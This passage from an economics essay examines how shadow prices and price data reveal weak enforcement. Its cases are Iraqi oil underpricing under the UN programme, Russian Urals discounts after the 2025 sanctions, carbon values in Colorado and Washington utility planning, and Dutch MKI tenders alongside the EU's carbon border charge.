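where Qₜ is the quantity sold, γₜ is the share of it that went to buyers willing to pay bribes, and ρ is the share of the gain that those buyers kept. Without the last two factors, the sum is $4.96 billion for Basrah Light and $1.14 billion for Kirkuk, using the resale prices.

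Hsieh and Moretti did not estimate γ or ρ from prices. For γ, they used a list of buyers published by the CIA and assumed that only individual traders paid. They had no data on ρ, so they tried several values. Iraq received $2.2 billion if traders kept a quarter of the gain and $0.7 billion if they kept three quarters.

The list of buyers is also evidence that bribery was the motive. Major oil companies, which have reputations to protect, held 23 of 67 contracts in 1997 but only 5 of 194 in 2001, when individual traders held 122. None of the buyers were major companies in early 2001, when the underpricing peaked. But not every bribe was cash. Volcker's inquiry found a cash payment in only one of its five purchases, and *Oil for What?* (2005) examines how the regime used underpriced contracts to reward its supporters.

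### Why volatility helped and a pricing rule hurt

Underpricing grew when the oil market was volatile. The UN overseers had to judge a month in advance whether Iraq's proposed price was fair, and no futures market existed for Iraqi oil. A low proposal stood out less in a volatile market, where it could pass for a reasonable forecast. Hsieh and Moretti measured volatility as the standard deviation of the price of Brent, the North Sea benchmark, over the previous ten weeks. An increase from $0.89 to $1.77, the 25th to the 75th percentile, was associated with $0.80 more underpricing of Basrah Light. Volatility thus hid the underpricing from officials who had to approve one price at a time, but researchers could still detect it with years of data.

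Weak supervision, as well as market volatility, may help explain why the worst underpricing began in the spring of 2000. Between July 1999 and August 2000, three of the four overseer posts were vacant, and the only remaining overseer, the Russian, was by many accounts inclined to approve Iraq's prices.

In September 2001 the UN introduced retroactive pricing, under which buyers learned the official price only after loading the oil. The overseers could then compare Iraq's price with actual market prices instead of forecasts. The link between volatility and underpricing disappeared, and the gap between Basrah Light and both Saudi grades returned to roughly its old level.

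The resale comparison gives a less clear result, with underpricing falling from $2.82 in 2000–2001 to $1.46 in 2002, still well above zero. Hsieh and Moretti note that buyers who commit to a cargo before they know its price will want a discount for the risk, and this may explain some of the remaining underpricing. Even so, a modest change in a pricing rule had a large effect, which researchers can see in prices without access to bank accounts.

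### Urals after the sanctions of October 2025

Urals, the Russian grade that served as a benchmark for Kirkuk, is now under sanctions itself. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries have restricted purchases of Russian oil and services for shipping it, and Russia has redirected most of its exports to Asia. Analysts track the effect through the Urals discount, the difference between Brent and Urals prices.

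Stricter enforcement lowers the price of Urals crude, whereas it raises the price of the bracket in the model c + e·k. The factory in Lax is cheap because nobody enforces the rule there. Urals is cheap partly because sanctions might be enforced, which makes buying it risky, as import bans do for goods made with forced labour. An Indian refiner that fears secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners who deal with a sanctioned company, will want a lower price.

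*Chaos is a blessing* (Rudnik, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, lists port prices from around the time of the US sanctions of 22 October 2025 on Rosneft and Lukoil, two of Russia's largest oil producers. The last column gives the same difference for ESPO, a Russian grade shipped from the Pacific port of Kozmino, mostly to China.

| Date | Brent | Urals, Baltic ports | Urals discount | ESPO discount |
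|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | $69.64 | $57.21 | $12.43 | $6.97 |
| 29 October 2025 | $65.01 | $52.54 | $12.47 | $8.23 |
| 26 November 2025 | $64.81 | $40.78 | $24.03 | $15.31 |
| 17 December 2025 | $60.61 | $36.80 | $23.81 | $14.31 |
| 28 January 2026 | $70.90 | $42.87 | $28.03 | $19.04 |
| 25 February 2026 | $70.69 | $40.66 | $30.03 | $16.47 |
| 11 March 2026 | $91.98 | $62.25 | $29.73 | $16.14 |

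A week after the sanctions, the Urals discount had not moved. A month later it had almost doubled, and by late February it was about $30, a level last seen in 2023. Rudnik attributes the increase to higher transport costs and to buyers' fear of secondary sanctions. He also says conditions favoured the sanctions, because oil was plentiful enough for India to buy elsewhere and Western governments were pressing it to do so during trade negotiations. By February, India's imports of Russian oil were nearly 70% lower than a year earlier. China took some of the surplus, but it could set the terms because Russia had few other customers.

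ESPO helps to separate these causes. Its discount grew by $9.50 between September and February, while the discount for Urals grew by $17.60. Both grades are Russian, but ESPO travels a short distance to customers who kept buying. If $9.50 is roughly what the sanctions cost Russian oil on an easy route, the remaining increase for Urals, about $8, comes from the longer voyage and the loss of Indian customers. But India withdrew partly because of Western pressure, so some of that $8 is also due to enforcement.

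Data on ships and sellers give more direct evidence. Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Oil Tracker*, found that only about 15% of the tankers sanctioned by the United States were still loading in Russia in August–December 2025, a stronger effect than any other country's sanctions had. Rosneft and Lukoil's share of crude exports fell from 51% in 2023–2024 to 19% in December 2025, while the share of newly emerging traders reached 29%. As in Iraq, obscure firms replaced well-known ones, which suggests that the sanctions changed who sold the oil even where it kept moving.

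### What the Hormuz crisis did to the comparison

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off much of the Persian Gulf's oil. Asian refiners turned back to Russia. Rudnik reports that the discount narrowed by $5 in the first week of March and that some cargoes for India sold at $4 to $5 above Brent. In his own port prices, however, the discount was still almost $30 on 11 March, because Urals had risen by about $22 and Brent by about $21. The discount had fallen from 42% to 32% of the Brent price, so quoting it only in dollars can be misleading.

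Enforcement changed in the same weeks. According to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026), the United States authorized shipments of Russian oil to India on 5 March and soon extended this to other destinations. The waivers formally covered only oil already on ships, but repeated extensions let large volumes through until the last one expired on 17 June. A before-and-after comparison around early March therefore measures the combined effect of the shortage and the waivers, and knowing the exact dates doesn't separate them.

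In August, two months after the last waiver had expired, Urals delivered to India again sold above Brent. MarineLink's *Strong Demand in India Flips Russian Urals to Premium* (2026) attributes the premium to Asian demand, new tension around Hormuz and drone strikes on Russian export terminals. Evidently the price could recover without a waiver when other oil was scarce enough.

By November, supplies from the Gulf were recovering and the port discount was back above $30, close to its February level. This time, though, the reports mainly mention competition from the Middle East and expensive shipping. A system given only the two discounts would have no basis for distinguishing their causes.

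### Thirty-one dollars at the port and two in India

*Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives Urals prices from the price agency Argus for the week to 6 November. Urals cost $65.63 a barrel at Baltic ports, $31 below Brent, and $94.38 delivered to India's west coast, $2.25 below Brent. The two prices differ by $28.75 a barrel.

Most of that went to whoever moved the oil. The Indian refiner got a discount of $2.25 a barrel, and the other $28.75 paid for ships, insurance and any traders in between. Freight from the Baltic port of Primorsk to India or northern China cost $28.60 to $32.70 a barrel. The lower figure, presumably for India, accounts for all but 15 cents of the $28.75.

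These are price assessments, not accounts of an actual voyage. Who profits can depend on the size of the ship. The quoted freight for an 80,000-tonne cargo from Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, was at least $39.90, about $9 more than the difference between the port price there and the Indian price. Freight for a 140,000-tonne cargo started at $26.80, which that difference would cover.

Some of the money may also return to Russia through shipping or trading firms with Russian owners. UNIAN's *Російською нафтою торгують з найбільшими знижками з липня*, citing Bloomberg, reports prices of $66.20 at port and $93.07 in India on 27 November, and says it is unclear how much of the difference Russia receives. A wide discount need not mean low revenue. Prime's *Средняя цена нефти Urals для расчета налогов в ноябре выросла* (2026) gives the Urals price that Russia uses for oil taxes as $70.82 in November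 2026, up from $44.87 a year earlier, although the port discount was wider in 2026. Actual export prices differ from this tax price.

Freight costs partly reflect enforcement, because sanctions on tankers reduce the number of ships available and make shipowners wary. But MarineLink's *Urals Prices Fall to Lowest in Six Weeks at Russian Ports* (2026) also mentions extreme war risks in the Black Sea and the Red Sea, which would raise the cost of shipping any country's oil. To separate the effect of sanctions from that of war risk, an analyst would need the freight rate for a similar tanker carrying unsanctioned oil through the same waters.

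The price also depends on the destination, even for the same oil under the same Western sanctions on its producers. In the same week in November, Urals delivered to the Chinese province of Shandong cost $114.69, which was $18 above Brent futures and $20 more than in India. Extra freight accounts for at most about $4 of the gap with India. An analyst quoted by Kommersant attributes the strong Chinese demand to import quotas that were due to expire at the end of the year.

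ESPO again gives a check on the port price. Kommersant's *Китай переварил наценку* puts ESPO at $91.50 in Kozmino in late November, $25 above Urals at the western ports. In September 2025 the gap was only $5.50. Both grades are Russian, so most of the new gap must come from routes and buyers rather than origin.

Brent is itself an imperfect substitute because Indian refiners choose between Urals and Middle Eastern grades, whose prices depend on a different benchmark, Dubai. Delo.ua's *Росія змушена збільшувати рекордно знижки на нафту для Індії*, relaying Reuters, explains that when Brent is more expensive than Dubai, Russian sellers have to offer a bigger discount to Brent to stay competitive. Saudi oil also gave Indian refineries a more valuable mix of products. For January 2027 deliveries, sellers offered Urals at $4 to $6 below Brent, and one trader thought they would need a discount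 of at least $10 to compete. These factors can widen the discount without any change in the sanctions or their enforcement.

### What an optimizer's price table would supply

The inference about Iraq needed a close substitute, a comparison of prices before and during the programme, and the dates of the rule changes. An optimizer that buys crude oil for a refinery would already have the substitute, because it needs data on which grades meet the refinery's requirements. The same is true of an optimizer choosing between brackets or alloys.

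A system with only a current price list sees one gap and no history, so it can't separate α from β and can't distinguish oil that is always worth $2 less from oil that became $2 cheaper when supervision failed. It could if it had old price lists, or if it received a new list every week and kept them all. Withholding past prices therefore weakens the signal with fairly little loss, since a program that only has to choose today's supplier rarely needs them.

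A price table doesn't list the dates either, but a system with a long enough price history could find some of them. In late 2001 the gap between Arabian Light and Basrah Light shrank abruptly, and a simple statistical test would detect the break. The system could conclude that something had happened to Iraqi oil in particular, but it would need another source to identify the cause as a UN pricing rule.

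A system would also need outside knowledge to tell whether a low price indicates weak or strict enforcement. Basrah Light was cheap because supervision was weak, but Urals became cheaper when sanctions were enforced more strictly. A system that had learned from brackets and tanned leather that cheap goods come from places with weak enforcement would wrongly infer from the drop in Urals prices that enforcement had weakened.

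How much of the underpricing a buyer sees also depends on the buyer's place in the supply chain. Iraq's official price was too low, but intermediaries took the gain, and the refiner bought the oil from a trader at about the market price. A table of refinery prices would therefore have shown little of the underpricing. Similarly, an Indian refinery's optimizer would be given a Urals price with a discount of $2.25. If someone corrected that price by adding the widely reported discount of $31, Urals would appear to cost $125.38, and the sanctions would be far easier to infer from the adjusted price than from the market price.

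For Urals, adding actual freight to a reference price would restore part of the signal, since the freight of $28.60 a barrel includes the cost of using scarce ships that risk sanctions. If the buyer instead charged a standard rate based on distance, the optimizer would choose Urals without counting a large cost that somebody has to pay.

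## The social cost of carbon in power-system planning

Electric utilities in several US states already run design optimizers on adjusted prices. They use capacity-expansion models to choose which power plants to build and close over the next few decades. Washington and Colorado require utilities to include a cost of carbon in this planning, even though they aren't billed for it. Utilities often publish runs with and without the carbon cost, which show fairly directly how a shadow price changes the resulting plan.

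### How the model chooses power plants

The model minimizes

Σₜ (Kₜ + Fₜ + pₜ·Eₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Kₜ is the cost of building and maintaining plants in year t, Fₜ is spending on fuel and purchased power, Eₜ is emissions in tonnes, and pₜ is the carbon value in dollars per tonne. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ discounts later costs. The plants have to meet forecast demand, with a margin for peak hours, and satisfy any law on the share of clean power.

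If a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh), a carbon value of $80 per tonne adds $32 to the modeled cost of each MWh. The model adds no such charge for a wind farm, so a high enough carbon value makes wind the cheaper choice.

Public Service Company of Colorado, a subsidiary of the utility Xcel, planned 2024 to 2050 in a single model run, so its choices for the 2020s took account of costs assumed for the 2040s. For the state's energy office, Bhandari, Frost and Wilson tested alternatives to this plan in *Operation of Comanche 3 and Pawnee* (2021). They had less time, so they solved six years at a time, with each run also taking the next three years into account.

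An expansion model represents how plants run rather coarsely. A second program, the production-cost model, takes the list of plants as given and calculates in more detail which ones run and when. Planners can put the carbon value into either program, both or neither.

### Two versions of a Colorado plan

A section of the Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 40-3.2-106*) requires utilities to report each optimized plan's cost without carbon and to state the cost of its emissions separately. The company also optimized its plans both ways, once with the social cost of carbon and once with carbon at zero. The Conservation Coalition (2024), made up of the environmental groups NRDC and Sierra Club, set out the results when it asked the state regulator to reconsider its decision. These are the two versions of what the company called its Least-Cost Plan:

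| | Carbon at zero | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| New gas | 800 MW | 619 MW |
| New wind and solar | 3,419 MW | 5,775 MW |
| New batteries | 1,420 MW | 1,420 MW |
| Cost without carbon | $43.608 billion | $43.984 billion |
| Cost with carbon | $50.509 billion | $50.197 billion |

Including the carbon value added 2,356 MW of wind and solar to the plan and removed 181 MW of gas. The plan cost $376 million more before counting carbon but $312 million less after counting it, as expected, because the program minimized the total including carbon.

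The regulator approved a different plan, in the version that set the carbon value at zero. According to the Coalition, the social-cost version of that plan would have emitted 69.2 million short tons of carbon dioxide from 2023 to 2030 instead of 73.2 million, about 5% less. It would also have cost $86 million less, not counting the cost of carbon. The lower cost is odd, because if the two runs had differed only in the carbon value, the solver could have found the cheaper plan in the zero-value run too. Perhaps the planners fixed different plants in advance, or the solver stopped slightly short of the minimum, since $86 million is only 0.2% of the total. The figure doesn't show that a carbon price makes electricity cheaper, though the Coalition may be right that the regulator chose badly.

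The regulator wanted a smaller plan, partly because of a surprise estimate of about $2 billion for new transmission, and its reasons had little to do with the carbon value. The Coalition replied that the company expected nearly the same transmission costs for every plan, including $1.956 billion for the one the regulator approved. The company had originally favoured the social cost of carbon. Testifying on its behalf, Hill explained in *Direct Testimony* that it had used that value to optimize its preferred plan. A shadow price corrects the optimizer's choice, but whoever picks from the optimizer's plans can still choose one produced without it.

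### Washington, where a law did more than the price

Puget Sound Energy's *Electric Analysis* (2021), part of a long-term plan by a utility in Washington, gives both the carbon value and a revealing set of runs. The value was $77.73 for a tonne emitted in 2022, rising to $108.10 in 2045, in 2019 dollars. The state's Clean Energy Transformation Act also requires 80% of electricity sales to come from non-emitting sources by 2030 and 100% by 2045. The company ran its model with both, with the carbon value alone, and with neither. These are the costs over 24 years, in billions of dollars:

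| Run | Power | Carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.32 | 9.27 | 18.59 |
| Carbon value only | 9.29 | 8.86 | 18.16 |
| Carbon value and clean-energy law | 15.53 | 5.09 | 20.62 |

The carbon value alone reduced the cost of emissions by 4%, and adding the law brought the reduction to 45%. Puget Sound Energy reports that without the law, the model built no renewable plants except some wind late in the period, which an older state law required.

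Under the law's plan, power costs $6.24 billion more than under the carbon value alone, and the plan avoids an estimated $3.77 billion of damage. At $78 to $108 per tonne, leaving out the wind farms was therefore correct by the optimizer's own standard. If both plans stayed the same, the carbon value would have to be about 1.7 times as high for the law's plan to break even, or roughly $130 in 2022 and $180 in 2045. The Biden administration's estimate was $190, which would have reversed the conclusion. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of burning less fuel, such as cleaner air.

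### Planning with a carbon value and running without it

After building a plant, a utility usually runs it whenever the price of power covers the cost of fuel. Suppose the gas plant above spends $30 per MWh on fuel, and the market price is above $30 for 5,000 hours a year but above $62 for only 1,000. If the planner adds the $32 carbon charge to hourly running costs, the plant runs for 1,000 hours in the model and emits 400 tonnes per megawatt of capacity. If the operators ignore the charge, the plant actually runs for 5,000 hours and emits 2,000 tonnes per megawatt, five times the figure the planner used to approve it.

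Puget Sound Energy's standard method avoids this by treating the carbon value as a fixed cost of having the plant. In the example, the model would calculate that the plant will run for 5,000 hours and charge it for all 2,000 tonnes when deciding whether to build it. The Washington Administrative Code (*WAC 194-40-110*) allows planners to assume that the carbon value doesn't affect operation. Invenergy, an energy developer, objected in its *Overall Comment on Use of the Social Cost of Carbon* and wanted an hourly charge, which it considered closer to the purpose of the law and to accepted practice for pricing environmental damage.

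The fixed charge suits a utility that runs its plants according to market prices, and the hourly charge suits one that will use the carbon value in deciding how to run them.

When Puget Sound Energy put the hourly carbon charge into the expansion model alone, the plan barely changed. When it also applied the charge in the hourly operating model, as a tax would, its own plants emitted less but it bought more power from others, and the reduction was modest once it counted the emissions from that purchased power. This looks like small-scale regulatory arbitrage, because some of the purchased power could come from plants outside Washington that the charge didn't cover.

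In Colorado, the regulator ordered the company to use the social cost of carbon when deciding which plants to run from the summer of 2022, and then approved a plan optimized with that cost set to zero. The company's original modeling had used the cost to choose plants but not to decide which ones to run. Bhandari and colleagues used it for both, and emissions fell. But they had also removed a rule that made the coal unit Comanche 3 produce at least 10% of its capacity each year, so the effect of the carbon cost alone isn't clear.

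Another of their comparisons shows how much such rules matter. In one run, Comanche 3 had to operate until 2030 regardless of cost. When they let the model switch it off from 2025 whenever it was uneconomic, total emissions in 2029 fell from 4.3 to 3.1 million short tons. Both runs used the same carbon value, but a shadow price can't change a decision that a constraint has fixed.

### Why estimates of the value differ so much

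Besides the ratio of multipliers used in DICE, economists can estimate the social cost of carbon by running a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with one extra tonne of emissions. The extra tonne causes slightly more warming and so slightly more damage in every later year. If ΔDₜ is the extra damage in year t, the social cost is

Σₜ ΔDₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ.

Much of the damage from carbon emissions occurs long after they are released, so the social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $100 a century from now is valued at $13.80 today at a rate of 2%, $8.50 at 2.5% and $5.20 at 3%. Bhandari and colleagues therefore ran their Colorado scenarios with carbon values calculated at both 2.5% and 3%.

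The 2026 edition of Richard Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon* contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Tol states them per tonne of carbon, and dividing by 3.67 converts them to prices per tonne of carbon dioxide. The mean is then about $112. A small number of very high estimates pull it above the most common values, which are between $14 and $20. One much-repeated estimate creates a second peak around $250. Papers new to this edition average $172, compared with $109 for the older ones.

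Some of this spread comes from assumptions that data can't settle soon. One model may assume that warming cuts income by a fixed percentage, and another that it slows economic growth. A loss of 1% of income stays at 1%, but losing 0.1 percentage points of growth every year leaves income roughly 9% lower after a century. Models also differ on whether people become less vulnerable to the climate as they get richer. This effect is absent from 81.5% of the estimates, and those that include it are on average about $34 lower. Some economists also give more weight to losses suffered by the poor.

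Even the mean depends on Tol's judgement. He gives more weight to better-quality estimates, progressively less to those above about $430 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and none to those above about $3,150. Without some weighting, a few papers could dominate the mean, because 27 papers published in 2021 supplied more than a third of all the estimates.

### From $190 to no official value

The US government's figure has varied almost as widely as the estimates in the literature. Friedman reports in the New York Times that it was $42 a ton under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order telling the EPA to consider eliminating the calculation from federal permits and regulations, and the EPA announced that it was revisiting the Biden figure.

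On 5 May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute "plainly required" it. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that he expected such occasions to be "zero to none". The next month the EPA proposed repealing carbon limits for power plants, and its cost-benefit analysis put no value on the additional emissions, according to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025).

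The guidance binds federal agencies, not state regulators. In August 2026 the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission, on its page *Social Cost of Carbon*, still told utilities to plan with the older federal estimates at a 2.5% discount rate. Elsewhere, utilities may leave out carbon. The Utah Public Service Commission (2026) describes a plan by the utility PacifiCorp that includes no charge for federal carbon policy in its expected case. Such a charge would reflect expected regulation rather than estimated damage, but either raises the price of gas and coal in the model.

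The administration argues that the metric is illogical, politicized and poorly supported by evidence, and that it has no basis in legislation. Clark went further and questioned whether humans are changing the climate. The executive order also claims that using the metric makes American industry uncompetitive and shifts business to less efficient foreign energy producers, which would increase environmental harm. Production can move to escape a carbon cost, as Puget Sound Energy's purchases suggest, but that is a reason to charge for the carbon in imports too, rather than to ignore it everywhere.

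Michael Greenstone, an economist who worked on the original federal metric, told Friedman that the new policy meant "feelings, not facts" would guide decisions. He said that basing a policy on the assumption that climate change does no harm doesn't make the assumption true.

*The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, written by an economist who helped produce the Biden estimate and published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues that nobody can meaningfully predict how today's emissions will affect societies centuries from now. The estimates leave out migration and conflict, and past data say little about how people will adapt to a climate they have never experienced. Adding up what people would pay to avoid damage also gives less weight to the poor, who can pay less. A modeler can get almost any number by replacing one reasonable assumption with another. The article still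 rejects the administration's conclusion, because a harm that nobody can quantify may be very large, and people buy life insurance without knowing exactly what their death would cost their families.

This argument is persuasive about the precision of the number, but a planning model needs some value for pₜ, and leaving the term out sets it to zero. Only 1.1% of the estimates in Tol's database imply that an extra tonne has a net benefit, so zero is a poor summary of the uncertainty. A planner can instead run the model at several values and look for plants that appear in every solution.

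The article also cites Britain, which in 2009 switched from basing its carbon value on estimated damage to basing it on its emissions targets. The value then works like the shadow price of a constraint. This method requires choosing an emissions limit rather than estimating damage in the year 2200. The United States has no binding national target from which to derive such a price.

### Counting the same tonne twice

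Where producers already pay for carbon, the market price includes some of the damage, and adding the full social cost counts that part twice.

Puget Sound Energy tested what would happen if Congress passed a carbon tax and the company also kept its planning value for carbon. In 2030 the planning value would be $67.67 per short ton and the tax $72.56, in 2012 dollars. The model would therefore charge about $140 for a ton whose estimated damage was less than half of that. It built fewer fossil-fuel plants and ran the existing ones less, but the damage estimate doesn't justify that outcome. Because the tax alone would exceed the estimated damage in 2030, the correct extra charge that year would be slightly negative.

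Double counting can also happen without a new federal tax. Washington's cap-and-invest programme limits total emissions and requires polluters to hold allowances. In comments on proposed rule changes, PacifiCorp (2025) asked the state to pause an increase in one of the programme's reserve prices. The Puget Sound Energy plan applied the social cost to power produced in Washington or delivered there, and also included California's carbon prices. A Californian gas plant selling to Washington could in principle incur both charges. Washington's planning rule forbids "unreasonable duplication or double counting" but leaves utilities to decide what is unreasonable.

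Subtracting the allowance price from the social cost doesn't entirely solve the problem. If the cap is binding and one utility emits a tonne less, another polluter can use the spare allowance. The utility's shadow price then changes who emits, and total emissions fall only if the state responds by tightening the cap.

Double counting also leaves an optimizer biased toward places that don't enforce their carbon taxes. Suppose two identical gas plants spend $35 on fuel and emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. Plant A's country collects a carbon tax of $50 per tonne, so A charges $55 per MWh. Plant B's country has the same tax but doesn't collect it, so B charges $35. If the buyer adds $80 per tonne to both, A costs $87 and B costs $67. The optimizer still buys from B, and the $20 enforcement gap remains in the prices. If the buyer instead adds only the part of the damage that each plant hasn't paid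 for, both cost $67. This achieves both choice correction and signal removal, but the buyer has to know what B actually pays rather than what the law says it should pay, which is the same problem as estimating e in the price model.

### What a carbon value leaves in the prices

A single carbon value per tonne corrects choices between fuels well, provided it is roughly right and nobody has already charged for the carbon. It adds the same cost to sources with equal emissions, so it does not remove the advantage a source gains when other rules go unenforced, such as the $4 per MWh a coal plant might save by dumping its ash in an unlined pit, or the wages a mine illegally withholds.

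Sometimes the carbon value slightly widens such a gap. A scrubber, which removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke, uses some of the plant's own electricity. If a plant illegally switches its scrubber off and so emits 2% less carbon per MWh sold, a carbon value of $80 gives it an extra advantage of $1.60.

Changes in the official value add a signal of their own. Suppose coal power costs $28 per MWh before carbon and gas power costs $35, with emissions of 1 and 0.4 tonnes. A buyer who followed the federal figure would have given the optimizer these prices:

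| Official value per ton | Coal | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| $42 | $70.00 | $51.80 |
| $5 | $33.00 | $37.00 |
| $190 | $218.00 | $111.00 |
| None | $28.00 | $35.00 |

The optimizer switches from gas to coal, back to gas, and then to coal again, although neither fuel has changed. (For simplicity, the table ignores inflation and the small difference between tons and tonnes.)

A system that keeps old price lists could also work out why the prices changed. In the last step, coal falls by $190, gas by $76 and wind by nothing. Ordinary market shocks don't reduce hundreds of prices on the same day in exact proportion to each input's carbon content. With a table of emissions, the system can divide each price change by the tonnes emitted and recover the old value of $190 a tonne. If it knows some American politics, it could also match the dates to changes of administration. It could then infer how seriously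 the government takes carbon, which would be harder to infer from market prices.

The signal can also appear in a single price list if the buyer uses each state's own planning value. The gas plant would cost $67 in Washington, which values carbon at about $80 per tonne, but only $35 in a state that counts no carbon. Using one value everywhere avoids this.

Washington has also avoided the steps over time, perhaps unintentionally. Its statute, as it appears in the Washington Department of Commerce's *Social cost of carbon background and discussion draft rules* (2019), refers to a federal table published in August 2016 and requires the regulator to adjust it for inflation. Neither the increase to $190 nor the guidance of May 2025 changed the number. The disadvantage is that new evidence doesn't change it either, and a utility in Washington still plans with less than half of the last federal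 estimate.

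## Charges built on default data in Dutch public works and at the EU border

Applying a carbon value requires knowing how many tonnes were emitted. A power company can calculate this from its fuel purchases, but a buyer of asphalt or steel rarely has such records from the supplier's plant. Two large schemes use default values where these data are missing. Dutch public clients use them to compare bids for roads and bridges, and the European Union uses them to charge importers for carbon.

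### From a road to a sum in euros

The Dutch environmental cost indicator (milieukostenindicator, MKI) starts from a life-cycle assessment, an inventory of the emissions and resource use that a product causes from raw material to disposal. The assessor multiplies each environmental effect by a shadow price and adds up the results. For a whole project the sum is

MKI = Σⱼ qⱼ · Σᵢ wᵢ·eᵢⱼ

where qⱼ is the quantity of material j, eᵢⱼ is the amount of effect i that one unit of it causes, and wᵢ is the shadow price of that effect. Specialist firms calculate the figures for products. Clients and contractors then combine them in DuboCalc, a program that belongs to Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for national roads and waterways. The agency publishes the rules for bidders in Rijkswaterstaat's *Protocol berekenen en aantonen MKI-waarde* (2025), which it attaches to nearly all the works it tenders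 across Europe.

A kilogram of carbon dioxide costs €0.05 in the older set of weights, or €50 per tonne, according to Volkshuisvesting Nederland (2024), a government housing site. A revised method, which Nationale Milieudatabase says applies to buildings from 1 July 2026, has higher shadow prices and covers 19 effects instead of 11, so scores are hard to compare over time. The 2024 plan for new homes raised the maximum score from 0.8 to 1.0, but the government still called it a considerable tightening because the new weights raise every house's score.

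Suppose that producing and laying a tonne of asphalt emits 60 kg of carbon dioxide, which adds €3.00 to the MKI at the older weight, and that the other effects add €2.00. (These figures and those for the tender below are invented.) The MKI is then €5.00 per tonne, or €500,000 for resurfacing a motorway with 100,000 tonnes of this asphalt.

For resurfacing work, Rijkswaterstaat's *Handleiding Gunnen met MKI voor GVO projecten* tells project teams to calculate a reference score, then set an upper bound, a lower bound and a notional discount. The agency subtracts the discount only to compare bids, and pays the winner the full price. For example, an upper bound of €500,000 might earn no discount and a lower bound of €300,000 the maximum discount of €400,000, with the discount rising in a straight line between them.

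| | Bidder X | Bidder Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €10,000,000 | €10,200,000 |
| MKI | €480,000 | €340,000 |
| Notional discount | €40,000 | €320,000 |
| Price used in the comparison | €9,960,000 | €9,880,000 |

Bidder Y wins, and the agency pays €200,000 more than X would have charged. Between the bounds, each euro cut from the MKI adds €2 to the discount, so a tonne of carbon dioxide that counts for €50 in the MKI counts for €100 in the tender. A contractor's optimizer should therefore minimize cost + 2·MKI. Below €300,000 the factor drops to zero, because further reductions add nothing to the discount. The bounds and the maximum discount therefore determine how strongly the tender corrects the choice as much as the official weights do.

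Nationale Milieudatabase (2022) describes the method as standard at Rijkswaterstaat and at ProRail, which manages the railways, and Weening (2022) counted more than 80 clients using it. According to one tender on TenderNed, the government's procurement site, the discount will also influence the bidders' suppliers. But the number of clients doesn't show how much their roads have changed. Measuring that would take something like Colorado's paired runs, with bidders designing the same project once with the discount and once without it.

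### When the contractor has no measurements

The Dutch national database includes generic figures, called category 3 data, for materials without producer-specific data. Suppose the €5.00 for asphalt is such a figure. A contractor whose own mix would score €4.00 but who can't document it has to use €5.00. This adds €100,000 to the project's MKI and reduces his discount by €200,000, so he has a good reason to pay for an assessment. A contractor whose mix would score €6.00 has an equally good reason not to, because without one he can use the lower generic figure.

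A surcharge on unverified data can give the second contractor a reason to use its own figure. At 30%, for example, the generic figure rises to €6.50, which is more than the €6.00 for the contractor's dirtier mix. The surcharge also penalizes a small firm that has a clean mix but can't afford the assessment.

A road-marking tender by Rijkswaterstaat required bidders to score at least 10% below the database's figure for thermoplastic lines. The notice gives a rounded value of €1,100 per kilometre of continuous line 20 cm wide. Bidders who had no data for the later stages of the product's life had to use generic values of €9.12 for transport and application, and €259.78 for everything from use to disposal and recycling. If €1,100 was the ceiling, a bidder using both values had €831 left for making the material. Under these rules, a firm gets no credit for unusually durable lines unless it has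 the data, and it does better to leave the later stages undocumented if its lines wear off quickly.

Like the flat surcharge in the worked example, a generic value doesn't change the price differences between suppliers of the same material. Suppose a factory can sell a marking cheaply because it illegally dumps solvent and the law isn't enforced. The marking's MKI is calculated as if the factory were average, so it leaves out the harm from the dumping. The bid is still low, and the optimizer still picks it.

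Measured data would correct this only for harms that the MKI covers. Weening lists several things it doesn't cover, including working conditions, deforestation and biodiversity. A quarry's discount on sand therefore counts the same in the comparison whether it comes from good geology or unpaid overtime.

### The EU's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing certain goods, mainly steel and aluminium. It is meant to stop production from moving abroad to escape the EU's carbon price, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage. Importers only had to report emissions until the end of 2025. Since January 2026 they also incur a charge, which they pay by buying certificates. Riddell and Bonnet (2026), in *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, set out the calculation. Leaving out two terms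 that are often irrelevant, the charge per tonne of steel is

P·(E − f·B)

where P is the certificate price, E is the emissions per tonne of steel, and B is a benchmark derived from the cleanest tenth of comparable EU plants. EU producers still get some emission allowances free, and f is the share of the benchmark that remains free. It is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034. The certificate price follows auctions of EU allowances, so it depends on the EU's emissions cap rather than on an estimate of climate damage. Eurometal's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026) gives it as €75.28 for the second quarter.

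One of the omitted terms is a deduction for carbon prices paid in the country of origin. It applies only if the producer effectively paid the price and received no rebate. The gas plant in the previous section whose government never collected its carbon tax would therefore get no deduction. Whoever wants the deduction has to document the payment, so the buyer doesn't have to find out what the plant paid. In June 2026 the detailed rules were still in draft.

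For E, an importer can use either measured emissions or a default value, which the European Commission sets for each product and country. The Commission marks up the default by 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, except for fertilizers, where the mark-up is 1%.

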